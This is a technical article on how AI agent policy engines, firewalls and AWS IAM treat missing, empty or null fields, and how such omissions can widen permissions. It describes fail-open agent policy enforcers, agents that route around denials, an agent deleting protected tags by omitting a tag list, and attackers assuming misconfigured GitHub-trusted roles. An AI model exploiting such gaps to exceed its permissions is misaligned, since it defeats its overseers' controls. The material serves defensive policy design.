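# Missing and empty fields in AI agent policies, and when an omission means allow

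## What a missing, empty or null field can mean in a policy

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the software around it carries them out. The model acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a function, such as one that reads a file or sends a payment. Administrators limit what an agent may do by writing a policy, a machine-readable set of rules that names tools, servers, files or arguments. The policy is usually a JSON or YAML configuration file. A program called a policy engine compares each tool call with the rules and returns a decision.

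Policies are rarely complete. Somebody skips a field that looks optional, misspells its name, or runs the file through another program that drops it. The policy engine must still return a decision, so its decision depends on an omission default, the meaning that the system gives to a missing field. These defaults differ between systems, so a missing list of payees can block every payment in one system and let the agent pay anybody in another.

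### How a policy engine decides on a tool call

Most of the vocabulary for describing these policies is older than AI agents. In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) divide a request into a subject who makes it, a resource, an action, and an environment, which includes anything else relevant, such as the time or earlier actions. A policy assigns a decision to each request. When an AI agent calls a tool, the subject is the agent or the person it works for, the action is the tool, and the call's arguments supply most of the rest.

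Some engines read their rules in order and stop at the first one that applies. *MetaPermit* (2026) gives a banking example in which a user asks an agent to look at recent transactions and return the excess on a dinner payment to a friend. The first three rules check that the request is actionable and comprehensible and that the tool fits the task. A money transfer fits, so the engine moves to the fourth rule, which compares the call's arguments with the user's request. If they do not match, the engine denies the transfer and returns the denial to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to continue only with calls that the original goal needs. Other engines collect every matching rule, and a single denial overrides any number of permissions.

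The effect of a denial also depends on when the check runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes denial before an action, which prevents it, from denial afterwards, which only withholds the result. For example, if a payment is denied afterwards, the money has already been sent.

The example for the rest of the discussion is a shop's customer-service agent with two tools, `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`. Its policy looks like this:

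```yaml
default: deny
rules:
  - tool: lookup_order
    effect: allow
  - tool: issue_refund
    effect: allow
    max_amount: 1000
    recipients: [acct-104, acct-221]
```

The agent now asks to refund 900 dollars to `acct-950`. The amount is under the maximum, so the decision depends on the recipient. With the policy as written, the engine denies the request.

### Five places where something can be absent

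The whole policy may be missing because the file does not exist or nobody attached a policy to the tool. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's calls from a separate machine. The gateway gives a user's policy precedence over the workspace's and falls back on a conservative built-in policy. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional policy enforcer that uses a language model to judge whether a proposed call complies with a security policy. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, found that when a tool has no policy, the enforcer judges the call against an empty one.

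A policy may exist but have no rule that matches a request. If the shop adds a tool called `cancel_order` and nobody writes a rule for it, the engine returns its default decision, which applies to any request that no rule covers. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi use the established term "closed policy" for a policy whose default does not grant access. In *aiAuthZ*, a tool absent from the policy gets the policy default, which is deny in the shipped configuration. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes the default a field of the policy itself, so a reader can see it without opening the manual. One value of that field makes the engine deny anything that no rule explicitly permits.

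A field can also be missing from a rule that does match, as when the `issue_refund` rule has no `recipients`. A misspelling has the same effect. The JSON library of the programming language Go (2010) ignores unknown keys unless the developer sets it to reject them, so a policy with `recipient` in the singular can load without an error and have no recipient list. The evaluation of *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, included a policy that named a parameter wrongly and left the real parameter unconstrained. Checking policies against the tools' schemas, which formally describe each tool's parameters, would have caught the error. Another policy in the same evaluation fixed which payment the agent could edit but left the new recipient unconstrained. A schema check would not necessarily have caught that, since a policy can omit a constraint and still use only valid names.

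Data can also be absent from the request. The call may lack its recipient argument, or the rule may depend on a fact that no program has looked up. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi give the example of a university policy that lets anyone who is not faculty enrol in courses. A student's request doesn't mention faculty status. Under what they call the implicit reading, an unlisted attribute is false, so the student is not faculty and may enrol. Under the explicit reading, the request must list "not faculty" before the rule applies. The explicit reading distinguishes "unknown" from "known to be absent", but it requires longer requests and leaves more cases without an answer.

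From this they derive a property they call safety. Write q ⊑ q′ when request q′ contains all the information in q and possibly more, and rank refusals below grants. A language is safe if

q ⊑ q′ implies p(q) ≤ p(q′)

for every policy p. In words, an incomplete request gets access only if the complete one would have. In a safe language it is enough that requests contain nothing false. In an unsafe one they must also leave nothing out, and some conditions in Amazon's cloud access control, which pass when a key is missing, put that burden on whoever builds the request.

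Lastly, the engine may produce no result because evaluation failed, for example when the policy is malformed, a rule compares a number with a word, or the server that holds the rules does not respond. An engine fails closed if it then refuses the action and fails open if it allows it. For record-keeping, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* adds a third state, "unevaluated", for actions on which the engine reached no verdict, because counting them as either compliant or violations silently distorts the reliability figures. Some engines, including Cedar, skip the rule that raised the error and evaluate the others. The agent loses some access if the skipped rule is a permission, but skipping a prohibition can let through a call that the rule was meant to block.

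Gemini CLI's enforcer fails open, returning ALLOW when the model's reply is empty or does not parse, or when the request to the model fails. Five of its six return paths allow the call. Two later guards would refuse the call if the checker raised an error, but the enforcer has by then turned the error into an ordinary ALLOW, so neither guard takes effect. Weng and colleagues found fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 open-source agent systems they studied. That count covers every use of a model's reply, including cases where a system continues with a default value after a bad answer, so the 30 systems do not necessarily all have this flaw in a permission check.

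### Allowlists, denylists and the missing set

An allowlist lists what the engine permits, and the engine refuses everything else. An empty allowlist of recipients therefore permits nobody. If the allowlist is missing, the engine has nothing to check a recipient against and must use a default. There are two possible defaults, and neither is a bug in itself. The engine can allow every recipient, on the reading that the author didn't want to restrict them, or refuse every recipient, on the reading that the author didn't permit any.

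Denylists are easier. The engine allows x if x ∉ D, where D is the list of refused recipients. An empty D, written `[]`, refuses nobody, and a missing D normally means the same, since the obvious default for a list of exclusions is an empty one. Allowlists are harder because an allowlist imposes no restriction only when it equals U, the set of all possible recipients, and no file can list U element by element. Authors who want "no restriction" therefore leave the field out or leave it empty and hope the engine will allow everyone.

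*Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching* (Crampton and Sellwood, 2018) uses explicit values so that nobody has to guess whether an empty field means everything or nothing. Each matching rule has a slot for a required relationship and a slot for a forbidden one. Either slot can hold the special value "all", which matches every request, or "none", which matches no request. For example, a rule for everybody has "all" in the required slot, and a rule with no exclusions has "none" in the forbidden slot.

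The refund policy has no such values. The table shows the decision on the 900-dollar refund to `acct-950` under each reading, and under a mix of the two that is easy to produce by accident.

| The `recipients` field | Any absent list means everyone | Any absent list means no one | Missing means everyone, empty means no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[acct-104, acct-221]` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `[]` | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
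| `null` | Allow | Refuse | Depends on how the program treats null |
| Missing | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

One line of code can determine which column applies. Take the Python line `if recipients and x not in recipients: refuse()`. Python treats an empty list as false, so the check is skipped when the list is empty, null or missing, and the engine behaves as in the first column. JavaScript treats an empty array as true, so the equivalent line runs the check and refuses the refund, as in the last column. It still treats null like a missing list, so a null value lets the refund through.

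Treating an empty list as "everyone" also means that an administrator who withdraws permissions one at a time tightens the policy at each step until the last, which removes the restriction altogether. Deleting `acct-221` from the two-entry list leaves the agent able to pay only `acct-104`. Deleting `acct-104` as well lets it pay every account.

### Null, and how one kind of absence turns into another

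Null is an explicit marker for "no value", and formats differ in how closely it resembles a missing field. In YAML, a key with nothing after the colon is null, so an author who types `recipients:` intending to fill in the list later has written a null. *Null Language-Independent Type for YAML™ Version 1.1* (Ben-Kiki, Evans and Ingerson, 2005) states that this is valid and different from not having the key. JSON Schema's reference page *null* makes the same distinction for JSON. *KEP-1929* (2020), a design proposal for default values in the container system Kubernetes, treats null more like a missing field. Unless a field's definition explicitly accepts null, the proposal replaces a null with the field's default value, or removes the field if it has no default. It treats `{"foo": null}` and `{}` as equal, but keeps `[]`, `{}`, zero and the empty string distinct from null.

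These differences matter most when a policy passes through several programs. *JSON Merge Patch* (Hoffman and Snell, 2014) defines a standard way to change a JSON document, in which a null in the patch deletes the field from the target. Suppose the company's base policy lists the two permitted accounts, and a regional administrator adds a patch with `"recipients": null`, meaning "no one in this region". The merge deletes the field. If the engine treats a missing list as permitting everyone, the patch allows refunds to all accounts. A patch with `[]` would have replaced the list with an empty one.

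Saving a policy can remove an empty list from it. Go's JSON library has an option called `omitempty` that leaves a field out of the written file when its value is empty, which includes any list of length zero, the number 0 and the value false. A program that uses this option can therefore turn `recipients: []` into a missing field when it loads a policy, changes an unrelated setting and saves it again. A `max_amount` of 0, which an administrator might use to suspend refunds, can disappear in the same way. The effective policy, meaning what the agent may do after defaults, merges and dropped entries, can then differ from the file that the administrator wrote and reviewed.

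### Why an omitted restriction permits more

A grant is a part of a policy that adds permission. A restriction removes or narrows it. In the refund policy the two `effect: allow` rules are grants, and `max_amount` is a restriction on one of them. Let Gᵢ be the set of requests that rule i would permit if it had no restrictions, Rᵢ the set of requests that meet its restrictions, and D the set of requests that some separate rule prohibits. The permitted set E is then

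E = ((G₁ ∩ R₁) ∪ (G₂ ∩ R₂) ∪ …) ∖ D

Deleting a grant removes one term from the union, so E shrinks or stays the same. Deleting a restriction widens its Rᵢ, at most to the set of all requests, and deleting a prohibition makes D smaller. In both cases, E grows or stays the same.

"Default deny" does not change this, because it applies only to requests that no rule allows. If the whole `issue_refund` rule is missing, no rule allows the 900-dollar refund, so the engine refuses it. If only `max_amount` is missing, and the engine treats a missing maximum as no maximum, a refund of 900,000 dollars to `acct-104` still matches a rule with the effect "allow", so the engine never applies the default. A vendor can truthfully advertise default deny even if an omitted field widens what the agent may do.

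Whether the `recipients` field is a restriction or a grant depends on the engine as well as on the policy file. If the engine takes a missing list to mean everyone, the field restricts a permission that exists without it. If a missing list means no one, the field works as a grant, because the rule permits nothing until somebody adds an account. The default for a missing field therefore determines whether that field is a restriction or a grant.

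### Vacuous truth

Many of these surprises follow from how logic treats empty sets. The statement "every element of S satisfies P" is true when S is empty, because there is no counterexample. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The statement "some element of S satisfies P" is false when S is empty, because there is no example. An engine that correctly implements "allow a refund when every condition in the rule holds" will therefore allow the refund when the rule has no conditions. An engine that correctly implements "allow a refund when the recipient equals some entry on the list" will refuse it when the list is empty.

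The same logic applies to the request. If `issue_refund` accepts several recipients and the engine checks that every recipient in the call is on the allowlist, a call with an empty recipient list passes. If the tool then falls back on a stored account, the money goes to a recipient that the engine never checked. Requiring at least one recipient before checking them all fixes this. Gemini CLI's empty policy is similar, because any action complies with every rule of a policy that has no rules.

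### Fail-safe defaults and the case for allowing

The classic argument for refusing by default comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who in 1975 listed eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. First, some objects in a large system will get too little thought, and denying access to those is safer. Second, mistakes are easier to notice. If a mechanism that grants access has a mistake, it tends to refuse somebody who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in one that excludes people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

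Saltzer and Schroeder apply the principle to a mechanism's underlying implementation as well as its outward appearance. Read literally, the principle covers the `recipients` field as well as the missing rule for `cancel_order`. An engine that refuses unlisted tools but treats a missing recipient list as allowing every recipient follows the principle only in part.

Their point about detection is weaker for agents than for people, because the refusal often goes to a model, which may try something else. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports simulated customer service trials in which this happened. Its engine denied calls in 68 of 600 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of them. In retail it denied calls in 131 of 1,368 trials, of which 108 succeeded. Those denials were for attempted policy violations, many of them refunds or charges with the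 wrong arguments, so the figures suggest that an agent can usually complete its task after a justified refusal. They also suggest that an agent could recover from a mistaken refusal without anyone finding out about it.

Refusing by default can do harm, especially in emergencies. A hospital that locks a doctor out of a record because a role is missing from a file may do more harm than one that lets the wrong person look. The same problem arises with robots. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a control layer that halts all actions if it crashes, and acknowledges that this may cause failures in time-critical operations. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) also refuses a robot's ordinary actions when fields are missing or the checker raises an error, but it keeps a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing dangerous force, in a separate policy with narrow conditions. This answers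 much of the objection, because the policy then grants emergency access explicitly. It works for robots because their useful emergency actions are few and known beforehand, but it is harder to apply in a hospital, where a doctor may need any record.

Incomplete grants also block harmless work. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail with formally verified rules, would have stopped a call in 76.2% of the harmless episodes on the DTap benchmark and in 72.6% of the attacks. The most common reason was missing authority. The deployment was read-only, so many of those refusals were intended, and an administrator who granted the necessary write access would see fewer. Some refusals also caused later calls to fail. In the medical tasks, the guardrail blocked a patient's registration, and most later calls failed because the patient did not exist.

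A policy engine can also hold a call for review instead of allowing or denying it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) specifies denial for a tool outside the authorized set, and review for missing evidence or an unavailable policy decision. Under these rules, the 900-dollar refund with no recipient list would wait for a person to check it. That is sensible when the shop has staff on duty, but if nobody is there, such as at three in the morning, the effect on the customer is the same as a refusal.

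## What firewall studies found about default and "any" rules

A firewall is a policy engine that allows or drops network connections. Auditors have counted the mistakes in real firewall policies, and their counts give some idea of how often a network is open because somebody left something out and how often because somebody wrote an overly broad rule.

### First match and the unwritten last rule

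A basic firewall rule has a source, a destination, a service and an action, which is either allow or deny. The source and destination are the machines at either end of the connection. The service is the kind of traffic, usually a protocol and a port number, such as TCP port 443 for secure web pages. An administrator can set the source, destination or service to "any", which matches everything.

Many firewalls check their rules in order and stop at the first match. In Google Cloud's *Firewall policy rule components*, for example, each rule has a numbered priority, the lowest number is checked first, and the search ends when an allow or deny rule matches. If no rule matches, an unwritten last rule applies the default decision, which on Fortinet's firewalls is to deny.

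Suppose the shop from the refund example has this firewall policy:

| Rule | Source | Destination | Service | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | the firewall itself | any | deny |
| 2 | any | web server | secure web, port 443 | allow |
| 3 | any | mail server | email, port 25 | allow |
| 4 | contractor | order database | SSH, port 22 | allow |
| 5 | office computers | internet | secure web, port 443 | allow |

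The contractor now tries to reach the order database by Telnet, an old, unencrypted remote-login service on port 23. No written rule matches, so the unwritten last rule denies the connection.

Either of two changes would open the port. If the default decision becomes allow, the contractor and everybody else on the internet can reach the port, as well as every other machine except the firewall, which rule 1 protects. If the service in rule 4 becomes "any" instead, the contractor can reach every port on the database and nobody else gains access. The default is still deny, but it doesn't affect the contractor because rule 4 matches first.

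Adding a rule 6 that denies the contractor Telnet would not help either, because the connection stops at rule 4. Network engineers call a rule like rule 6 shadowed. Shadowing can be hard to spot when several rules cause it together. *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* (2019) gives a five-rule example in which rule 4 denies traffic from addresses ending in 15 to 45. Rule 1 already denies the traffic from 15 to 30, and rule 2 accepts the traffic from 31 to 45, so rule 4 never takes effect.

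### Wool's audit of 37 firewalls

*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) was the first published count of errors in real corporate rule sets. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University and co-founder of the firewall-audit company AlgoSec, analyzed 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001, with an average of 144 rules each. All came from Check Point's FireWall-1: one from version 3.0, seven from 4.0, 27 from 4.1 and two from a later release called NG.

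An outside auditor doesn't know what each company meant to allow, so Wool counted only violations of well-established guidelines. The table lists the 12 errors from most to least common, with the likely origin of each.

| Error | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Outbound rule with "any" as destination | Broad rule |
| Address group that covers machines on both sides of the firewall | Broad definition |
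| Inbound rule with "any" as service | Broad rule |
| Access to the firewall itself over insecure protocols | Broad rule |
| Management of the firewall from outside the network | Broad rule |
| ICMP (used by tools such as ping) from anywhere to anywhere | Vendor default before version 4.1 |
| Remote procedure calls, an insecure Unix service | Broad rule |
| More than five management machines | Broad list |
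| NetBIOS (Windows file and printer sharing) | Broad rule, or no rule to drop it |
| DNS (internet name lookup) over UDP, anywhere to anywhere | Vendor default before version 4.1 |
| No "stealth rule" denying traffic to the firewall itself | Missing rule |
| DNS over TCP, anywhere to anywhere | Vendor default before version 4.1 |

Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had just one error. Almost 80% had inbound rules that allowed any service, and a similar share allowed insecure access to the firewall itself. Wool concedes that the two most common errors are debatable, since careful administrators can use other rules to make an "any" destination safe.

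Broad rules are the most common errors in the table, and the three rarest errors all come from a default or an omission. A rule set does not record whether the administrator chose "any" or left the field blank in a program that treats a blank as "any". Some of the errors marked "broad rule" could therefore be omissions too.

### The larger audit of Check Point and Cisco firewalls

Wool (2010) repeated the exercise in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005. Of these, 54 came from Check Point firewalls (four from version 4.0, 30 from 4.1 and 20 from NG) and 30 from Cisco PIX firewalls (versions 4.4 to 7.0). This time Wool looked for 36 errors that could occur on either product. Twenty-one concerned traffic entering the network, nine traffic leaving it and five traffic between its internal parts. The remaining error was any rule that allowed every service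 to every destination.

Most of the inbound errors let in traffic to risky services, such as Telnet, remote procedure calls, databases and file sharing. Companies need to let in some web, email and DNS traffic, so Wool counted it as an error only when it could reach more than 256 addresses, since few networks have that many servers of one kind.

More than 80% of the firewalls let over 256 machines send email directly to the internet, though this can be appropriate for a small company without its own mail server. More than 60% allowed outbound peer-to-peer file sharing, and more than 60% had a rule allowing every service to every destination. Over 45% let DNS, file transfer or email traffic reach more than 256 internal addresses, and 42% allowed inbound Windows file sharing, which several internet worms had exploited.

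Almost 80% of the firewalls in the 2004 study allowed inbound "any" service. In the later study, this error ranked 26th of 36, below Windows file sharing at 42%. The samples and counting rules differ too much to be sure that this reflects an improvement. In the later study, Wool did not count a specific error if the rule behind it also triggered a more general one.

One of the 36 errors comes directly from a missing field. Wool (2009) explains in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, the technical report behind the article, that a PIX treats a missing port number as "all ports". When a PIX let in TCP traffic on every port, it was often because someone had forgotten to specify the port. So the port number is a restriction, like `max_amount` in the refund policy.

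The three errors for opening all TCP ports (inbound, outbound and internal) were the rarest of the 36, but administrators may have forgotten the port more often than this suggests. If earlier rules denied a few ports, Wool counted the opening as "TCP on 2,000 or more ports", and the outbound version of that error was the eighth most common. The totals also combine PIX firewalls with the more numerous Check Point ones, so they don't measure how often administrators omitted the port.

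### Complexity, versions and defaults

Both studies found more errors in more complex rule sets. In 2004 Wool measured complexity as

RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

where objects are the named machines and groups that rules can refer to, and i is the number of network interfaces. The last term counts the pairs of interfaces that traffic can pass between. The number of errors rose roughly as ln(RC) + 1.5. Only rule sets with an RC under 100 had three errors or fewer, and two rule sets that small still had six or more.

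This measure did not suit the PIX, which has a separate list of rules for each interface, so the later study used a new one called firewall complexity, or FC. For Check Point it is

FC = rules × interfaces + objects

and for the PIX it is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to allow for standard text. The fitted line was

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10

which predicts 14 errors at an FC of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000.

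Wool concludes that "small is beautiful" and recommends adding a separate firewall for a new part of the network instead of more rules on the main one. The correlation between complexity and errors is weaker support for this than it looks, because Wool counted each error once per firewall, however many rules caused it. A longer rule set therefore had more chances to trigger each error on the list. Splitting the rules across two firewalls could lower the count for each without closing any ports. Experiments in which people read and repair access rules test more directly whether complexity confuses administrators.

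The PIX firewalls had a median of six errors, against 14 for Check Point. Part of the gap came from their simpler configurations, but they also had about five fewer errors than Check Point firewalls of similar complexity. This advantage disappeared among the largest PIX configurations, though there were only five of them. Wool suggests that the PIX was harder to learn and so encouraged smaller configurations. The PIX treated a missing port as "all ports" but still had fewer errors overall, so one risky omission default doesn't reliably predict how well administrators configure a product.

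Newer software seemed to help in the 2004 study. Before version 4.1, Check Point's default settings allowed ICMP and DNS over UDP and TCP from anywhere to anywhere. Version 4.1 turned these settings off by default and added a setup wizard that wrote a stealth rule and a rule to drop NetBIOS. An administrator who accepted the new defaults and the wizard's rules would avoid five of the 12 errors. The average fell by only about half that, from 9.63 errors in the eight older rule sets to 7.17 in the 29 newer ones. Wool attributes the smaller drop to upgrades, which converted the old rule set and kept its insecure settings, so the changes helped only people who installed a new firewall or wrote a new policy.

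The later study found no such trend for either vendor. All 36 errors depended on rules that administrators wrote, and neither vendor had changed how those rules worked. Wool attributes the earlier improvement to the changed defaults. Safer defaults can therefore prevent errors caused by unsafe defaults, mainly in new installations, but they do not help administrators write narrower rules.

### What later measurements add

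Wool's figures describe rule sets, and neither study connects an error to a break-in. An open port does little harm if no vulnerable program is listening on it. Wool points to the success of the Blaster and Sapphire worms, which a well-configured firewall could easily have blocked, but that is indirect evidence. The samples also don't give a reliable error rate for the hundreds of thousands of other firewalls then in use, because the companies studied had all sought an audit, some because they felt their rule sets had become too complex to manage.

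Later researchers have mostly measured what is reachable from outside, which avoids the bias toward audit customers but does not reveal the firewall rules. *Don't Forget to Lock the Back Door!* (Czyz, Luckie and colleagues, 2016) examined 520,000 servers and 25,000 routers that used both IPv4 and its successor, IPv6. SSH, Telnet and SNMP, a network-management protocol, were more than twice as open over IPv6 as over IPv4. Administrators who restrict a service on IPv4 but forget IPv6 would produce this result, so it is good evidence that omissions matter, although a scan cannot show why a particular port is open.

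Home networks have a similar problem. On IPv4, home routers usually let many devices share one address, which happens to block unsolicited connections from outside. IPv6 removes that protection, and *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025) found that millions of home routers do not turn on their firewalls to replace it. The omission is also easy to miss. The researchers' IPv4 scans led some network operators to complain or report a suspected infection, in some cases within four minutes, but the same scans over IPv6 produced no alerts. The study recommends that manufacturers turn the firewall on by default.

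Cloud providers offer small firewalls, often called security groups, that administrators attach to virtual machines. In *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code*, Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2023) scanned 812 open-source projects that define cloud systems in Terraform, a configuration language. Their example of a bad access policy is a security group that accepts traffic from any source, the same mistake as Wool's broad inbound rules. The projects followed good practice for access policies more than for any other category. These projects were public code on GitHub, which may not resemble what companies run.

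The monitoring company Datadog (2023) found at least one port open to the internet on 7% of Amazon's virtual machines, 3% of Microsoft Azure's and 12% of Google Cloud's. It attributed part of a general improvement in cloud security to safer provider defaults. These rates are much lower than Wool's, but Datadog counted machines rather than rule sets, so its results do not show that administrators now write better rules. Exposure is still common when counted by organization. Orca Security's *2025 State of Cloud Security Report* (2025) found that 38% of organizations with sensitive data in their databases had exposed those databases to the public.

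Of Wool's findings, the importance of defaults has the clearest later support, including from outside firewalls. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that Azure creates its AI resources with long-lived access keys by default, and that 97% of Azure organizations leave this default unchanged. None of these later measurements tests whether complex rule sets still contain more errors.

### When an address group becomes empty

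Firewall rules often refer to a named group of addresses, so an administrator can change the group without editing the rules. If somebody removes the last address, the rule has an empty source or destination. In *FMC 6.2 Access Rule Empty Object Group*, a post on Cisco's user forum, nevin.maurice1 asked whether the firewall would then treat the field as "any" or skip the rule. The question had 896 views and no replies.

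NetCitadel's *Using Empty Groups*, part of the Firewall Builder manual, explains how that tool handles empty groups. Firewall Builder compiles rules into the format that a particular firewall needs. By default, it stops with an error when it finds an empty group. An administrator can tell it to ignore empty groups instead, and it then removes the group from the rule. If that leaves the field empty, the compiler drops the whole rule, because an empty field would mean "any".

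The manual's example is a rule that gives a group of student computers access to the internet. Staff withdraw a student's access by removing the student's computer from the group. As with the refund policy's list of accounts, removing the last computer would give every computer access if the compiler treated the empty field as "any". Dropping the rule avoids this, but dropping a rule that denies access to a group of known attackers would remove the block.

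Cisco's approach has the same limitation. According to Cisco's *Rule and Other Policy Warnings*, an administrator can deploy a rule with an empty group after a warning, but the rule has no effect. A missing group can also cause trouble. If a Google Cloud rule names an address group that does not exist, Google removes that filter. An inbound rule matches traffic from any of its listed sources, so removing one source narrows the rule as long as another remains.

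Earlier versions of Fortinet's firewall software rejected an empty address group with an error, but Fortinet's *Allow empty address groups* describes a newer version that accepts one. Administrators can now create a group before they have addresses to put in it, but they no longer get an error if they forget to fill it.

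## AWS IAM conditions that pass when a key is missing

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, checks requests with a policy engine, Identity and Access Management (IAM). IAM refuses any request that no policy allows. But policies can contain conditions, and several kinds of condition are true when the request lacks the information they test.

### How IAM reaches a decision

An IAM policy consists of statements, each with an effect, Allow or Deny, and a list of the actions and resources it covers. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* describes a statement's condition as optional. A condition compares a key, such as the caller's IP address or job category, with values in the policy. AWS calls the keys and values that come with a request the request context.

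IAM refuses requests by default, which AWS calls an implicit deny. Many firewalls stop at the first matching rule, but IAM refuses a request if any Deny statement matches it, whatever the other statements allow. If no Deny matches, the request still needs at least one matching Allow, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*. Cedar, a newer policy language from AWS, has the same structure.

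Suppose one statement allows the shop's agent to read all order records and another denies it access to the archived ones. The agent can then read only current orders. It can't delete any orders, because no statement covers deletion.

As with the refund policy, the default has no effect once an Allow statement matches, so a condition that is true by accident can let a request through.

### What each operator does with a missing key

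A condition's operator determines how IAM compares the key with the policy's values. The table shows the results for a condition that lists the single value `finance`. Most of these results come from the operators page of AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*.

| Operator | Key is `finance` | Key is `sales` | Key is empty | Key is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `StringEquals` | True | False | False | False |
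| `StringNotEquals` | False | True | True | True |
| `StringEqualsIfExists` | True | False | False | True |
| `StringNotEqualsIfExists` | False | True | True | True |
| `ForAllValues:StringEquals` | True | False | True | True |
| `ForAnyValue:StringEquals` | True | False | False | False |
| `Null` set to `"false"` | True | True | False | False |

AWS documents the result of an empty value only for `ForAllValues` and `Null`. The other entries in that column are based on the assumption that IAM compares an empty string like any other string.

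`ForAllValues` and `ForAnyValue` are for keys that can hold several values, such as the names of all the tags in a request. `ForAllValues` requires every value in the request to match the policy, so it is true when there are no values. `ForAnyValue` requires at least one match, so it is false in that case. `Null` tests only whether a key is absent, and setting it to `"false"` requires the key to exist and have a value.

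A condition that is true when its key is missing is dangerous in an Allow statement because it lets the request in. In a Deny statement, that condition blocks the request, and the risk comes from conditions that are false when the key is missing. For example, one of AWS's sample statements denies copying stored files over an unencrypted connection by checking whether `aws:SecureTransport` equals false. If the key were missing, the condition would be false and the denial would not apply.

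`StringNotEquals` therefore works well in a Deny statement, where "deny unless the department is finance" also denies a caller with no department. An Allow statement that uses the operator to admit everyone except sales also admits callers with no recorded department.

Operators that ignore missing keys are useful when a request involves several kinds of resources. To start a virtual machine on AWS, a user needs permission for the machine itself and for other resources, such as its disk image and security group. An administrator might use the key `ec2:InstanceType` with the operator `StringLike` to allow only certain machine types. The disk image has no machine type, so the condition is false for it and the user can't start any machine. `StringLikeIfExists` avoids this by applying the test only to resources that have the key. However, IAM then can't distinguish a resource that never has a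 machine type from one whose machine type is missing for some other reason.

These rules are hard to apply correctly, even for AWS. The operators page has an example that uses `ForAllValues:StringNotLike` to deny access to storage outside two parts of a company. All three results in the accompanying table, including the one for a missing key, appear to be the opposite of what the page's own rules imply.

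### An allow statement that a request without tags can satisfy

Tags are labels that administrators attach to cloud resources. An administrator wants the shop's agent to be able to remove two tags from virtual machines, `cost-center` and `environment`, and no others. A first attempt might look like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "ec2:DeleteTags",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:444455556666:instance/*",
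  "Condition": {
    "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
      "aws:TagKeys": ["cost-center", "environment"]
    }
  }
}
```

If the agent asks to delete `environment`, the condition is true and IAM allows the request. If it asks to delete `environment` and `dept`, the condition is false, because `dept` is not on the list. If it names no tags, the request presumably has no `aws:TagKeys` key, so the condition is true and IAM allows the request.

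The tag list is optional in the delete command, and when a caller omits it, AWS deletes all the user-defined tags on the machine. An agent that can't delete `dept` by name can therefore delete it by omitting the list. Other policies may depend on the deleted tags. For example, a Deny statement that protects machines tagged as production would stop protecting a machine that has lost the tag.

AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* gives the corrected version, which adds a second test:

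```json
"Condition": {
  "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
    "aws:TagKeys": ["cost-center", "environment"]
  },
  "Null": { "aws:TagKeys": "false" }
}
```

Both tests must now be true. A request that names no tags fails the second, so the implicit deny applies. AWS recommends always adding the second test when an Allow statement uses `ForAllValues`, but an example on the operators page of its own documentation allows the creation of log sources with `ForAllValues` alone, and the results there show that a request without the key matches.

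An empty list in the first version would be worse. According to the security company Tenable's *Ensure there is no IAM policy with a condition element having ForAllValues*, a `ForAllValues` condition with an empty value matches only requests that lack the key. An administrator who emptied the list to withdraw permission for the two tags would leave the agent able only to delete every tag at once. Tenable rates this mistake as low severity, which seems too mild when a request without the key deletes every tag. With `ForAnyValue`, emptying the list would remove the permission entirely, because an empty value never matches, according to Tenable's *Ensure there is no IAM policy with a condition element having ForAnyValue*.

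### Roles that any GitHub repository could use

The best-documented omissions in IAM are conditions missing from the policy itself. An IAM role is a set of permissions that a person or program can borrow for a limited time, and its trust policy determines who can borrow it.

Many companies use GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for code repositories, to install new versions of their software on AWS. Since 2021, GitHub has been able to give each job a signed token, which AWS exchanges for temporary credentials through the OpenID Connect protocol, so companies no longer need to store permanent access keys on GitHub, where they can leak.

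The token has an audience, which is normally AWS's token service, and a subject, which names the repository and often the branch. If the shop deploys its refund agent this way, the trust policy should test both. In this condition, dots replace the GitHub address at the start of each key:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "...:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "...:sub": "repo:example-shop/refund-agent:ref:refs/heads/main"
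}
```

Without the test on the subject, a job in any GitHub repository can use the role. An attacker creates a repository, runs a job that requests a token, and sends the token to AWS with the role's identifier. AWS checks that GitHub signed the token and that the audience is correct. The audience is the same for every customer, so the token passes and AWS issues the credentials. The attacker needs the role's identifier, but many companies publish it in their workflow files.

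The way `StringEquals` handles a missing key gives no protection here, because the attacker's token has a subject and the policy doesn't test it.

### How many roles lacked the condition

Security researchers have measured this by collecting role identifiers from public repositories and trying to use them. The largest scan with a reported total, Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* (2023), tested about 1,500 AWS roles and Google Cloud service accounts. Dozens had no condition on the subject, which suggests a rate of a few percent.

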